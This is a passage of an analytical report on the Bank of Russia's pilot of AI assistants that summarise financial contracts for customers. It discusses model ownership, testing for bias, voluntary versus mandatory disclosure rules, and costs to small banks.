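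An assistant on the regulator's website, where customers could upload a contract from any firm, would be more independent, but far fewer people would probably use it because they would have to know about it and make the effort. Putting the memo in the app instead seems a reasonable compromise if someone outside the bank can check the memo. For standard terms, the Bank of Russia could publish a reference memo on each product, which anyone could compare with the version in the app.

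### Who owns the models

All three models named in CNews' account of the pilot come from groups that own banks. Sber is a bank, and Yandex has owned one since 2021. The pilot's other three models may have no connection to a bank.

Companies outside finance already build on GigaChat. CNews' *«Логистическая платформа ATI.SU» запустила ИИ-ассистента* (2026) describes a freight company's assistant that runs on it. A bank that competes with Sber would be in a more awkward position, because Sber's model would describe the bank's deposits to the bank's own customers. If the model ran on Sber's computers and read individual contracts, it would also process the rates and limits the bank offers. The bank could avoid this by running the model on its own servers, if it could afford them.

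At least one participant in the pilot sells one of the products tested. A company release in the newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant) on 2 October names DOM.RF, a state-controlled housing finance group whose bank offers mortgages, and mentions ten other companies. This probably explains why Mamuta spoke of ten participants and the FinTech Association of eleven. Firms that help test a tool for describing their own products could influence it, though they also know the contracts best.

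A bank's ownership of the model is not in itself evidence of bias. Leaving out a penalty to help the owner would be risky, because anyone could discover the omission by reading the contract. Softer wording would be harder to notice and could be unintentional, for instance if the model was trained on more of its owner's advertising than other banks'.

The Bank of Russia could test quite cheaply whether GigaChat favours Sber. It could take deposit contracts from several banks and make two copies of each, one with Sber's name and one with a competitor's. GigaChat would write a memo on each copy from the same prompt, and lawyers could check the memos against a single list of important terms and count the omissions under each name. Omitting a penalty makes a deposit look better, so if the model did this in 10% of the memos about rivals and 5% of those about Sber, the bias would run against Sber.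 The reverse would suggest favouritism towards Sber. The regulator would need about 430 memos under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The shared prompts are the best support for Mamuta's claim, and they also make this test meaningful. If every bank wrote its own prompt, nobody could tell whether a mild memo came from the model or from the bank's instructions. With one prompt and one contract, any consistent difference must come from the name. The regulator may already have run such a test during the pilot, but neither Mamuta nor the FinTech Association has mentioned one.

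| Meaning of neutrality | What supports it | What threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of firms | Common verified prompts | Models owned by competitors; limits on length |
| Independence from the seller | The regulator's approval of the prompts | The seller's control of the screen and the contract's wording |
| Explaining without recommending | A memo on one contract, with no comparison | Choice of wording and order; later plans for recommendations |

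### The consultation on AI rules

The Bank of Russia described an early version of the project in part of one item in the consultation paper's list of plans. It wrote that it could verify the use of AI to analyse and summarise product terms, which would give firms a common format and help people judge whether a product suited their situation and appetite for risk. It also envisaged a later AI agent that could record a violation of a customer's rights, help her prepare the documents and send the complaint to the right authority. That agent would act against the seller, so its independence would matter even more than the memo's.

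For AI in general, the paper favours *soft regulation*, meaning recommendations and collections of good practice rather than binding rules. But the Bank of Russia's monitoring of the AI ethics code should show which recommendations firms ignore and why, and the bank may make some of them binding, especially those that reduce risk.

The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) announced the outcome on 28 May. Soft regulation would continue, as would *technology neutrality*, the principle that rules should not favour one technical solution over another. Business Magazine's *CB Announces Soft Regulation and Trusted Data-Sharing Platforms for AI* (2026) reports 112 respondents, including banks, insurers, securities firms, industry associations and infrastructure organisations, but mentions no consumer group. Firms that would have to follow the rules are likely to prefer light ones, so the outcome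 is weak evidence about what would serve customers.

It is even weaker evidence about a compulsory memo. The paper covered topics from fraud detection to data sharing, and a respondent could oppose strict rules on how banks use AI while accepting a duty to explain a deposit. The existing rule on the full cost of credit, for instance, does not regulate the software a bank uses to calculate it.

### Why voluntary use may fail

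The firms with the worst terms have the least reason to volunteer, but according to a well-known economic argument, they would end up disclosing anyway. Suppose four banks offer deposits with the same advertised rate, and their hidden conditions cost a typical customer 0, 1,000, 4,500 and 9,000 rubles. The bank with no hidden cost offers the memo, since it has nothing to lose. Customers then assume that a bank without a memo has the average cost of the remaining three, about 4,800 rubles. This makes the bank with the 1,000-ruble cost look worse than it is, so it starts offering the memo too. The average for the last two is now 6,750 rubles, so the bank with the 4,500-ruble cost follows. Customers can then infer that the one bank without a memo has the highest hidden cost.

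The argument holds only if customers notice that a memo is missing and suspect the worst. Many borrowers in the Bank of Russia's own study had not finished reading the documents they received. If customers don't notice, they treat a bank that provides no memo as though it had no hidden conditions, and the bank with the 9,000-ruble cost gains the most from not providing one. This seems much closer to how people buy deposits, and it is the best reason for a rule.

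A bank can also accept a recommendation without doing much for its customers. The consultation paper reports that 88% of financial firms that regularly use or are piloting AI let customers switch to an employee. Some offer this openly, but at others the customer has to ask, and it may not be obvious that she can. A bank could similarly place the memo three menus deep and still report that it had followed the recommendation. A useful rule would therefore have to require the memo and specify where and when it appears.

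The planned six-month review may not reveal these problems. If mostly banks with simple terms switch the assistant on, the regulator will be looking at the contracts for which the memo matters least. The review could measure how many people open the memo and understand it, but it would come too early to count most of the unpleasant surprises the memo is supposed to prevent. A customer who opens a 12-month deposit in January 2027 will not learn what it earned until January 2028, and many kasko policyholders will not have made a claim by July.

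### Why a rule could do harm

The cost would fall most heavily on small firms. Suppose connecting, testing and supervising the assistant costs a bank 10 million rubles a year. A bank with five million contracts would pay 2 rubles per contract, while one with 5,000 would pay 2,000 rubles. The Bank of Russia's survey, published with the consultation paper, found that only one in five financial organisations used AI. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) reports the regulator's view that AI has spread among the 12 systemically important banks, possibly because they have the money to develop it.

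A shared service would remove much of this cost, and so would memos on standard terms, since a small bank may offer only a few deposit products. Individual contracts are harder because they contain confidential data. At the time of the consultation paper, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, was considering a bill that would let financial firms send such data to outside cloud services. Without that permission, a small bank might have to buy its own equipment. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but their customers also sign contracts they don't understand.

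The other danger is that a rule prescribing a particular model or the exact text of a prompt would lock in an immature technology. A rule could also force banks to offer memos before anyone had settled who is liable for errors in them.

The regulator's commitment to technology neutrality and the example of the full cost of credit suggest a way around the first of these problems. The Bank of Russia could require a memo with certain contents, shown before signature and accurate to a set standard, and let firms decide how to produce it. A small bank with three deposit products could have a lawyer write the memos, while a large one could use the assistant and replace the model whenever a better one passed the tests. This seems a better rule than requiring firms to install the assistant.

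Customers would probably accept this more easily too. In an October 2025 survey by the Russian pollster NAFI, which the consultation paper cites, 43% of bank customers viewed the introduction of AI in banking positively, but only 16% were ready to open a deposit with its help. Firms could be required to offer a memo without customers having to use a chatbot.

### From recommendation to law

Binding rules have sometimes quickly followed the Bank of Russia's recommendations. On 20 March 2020, the bank recommended that lenders restructure the loans of borrowers who had caught COVID-19. Two weeks later, Federal Law No. 106-FZ gave borrowers whose income had fallen by more than 30% the right to pause payments for up to six months if the loan was below a set size. The bank kept recommending that lenders help people who did not meet these conditions.

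Parliament acted quickly because of an emergency, so the case is a poor guide to how soon a rule on memos might come. It better illustrates what changes when a recommendation becomes law. The regulator had been able to appeal to lenders' goodwill, but parliament had to decide exactly who qualified. A rule on memos would have to be as precise about which products it covers, when the customer must see the memo and how many errors are allowed.

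Making the assistant compulsory might also require a new law. The Bank of Russia can issue binding rules only on matters within its legal powers, and a duty to explain contracts through a new kind of document may fall outside them. In that case, a bill would follow a successful review in the summer of 2027, and the voluntary stage could last well beyond six months. The draft strategy for 2027–2029 commits the regulator only to extending the pilot to banks as a recommendation.
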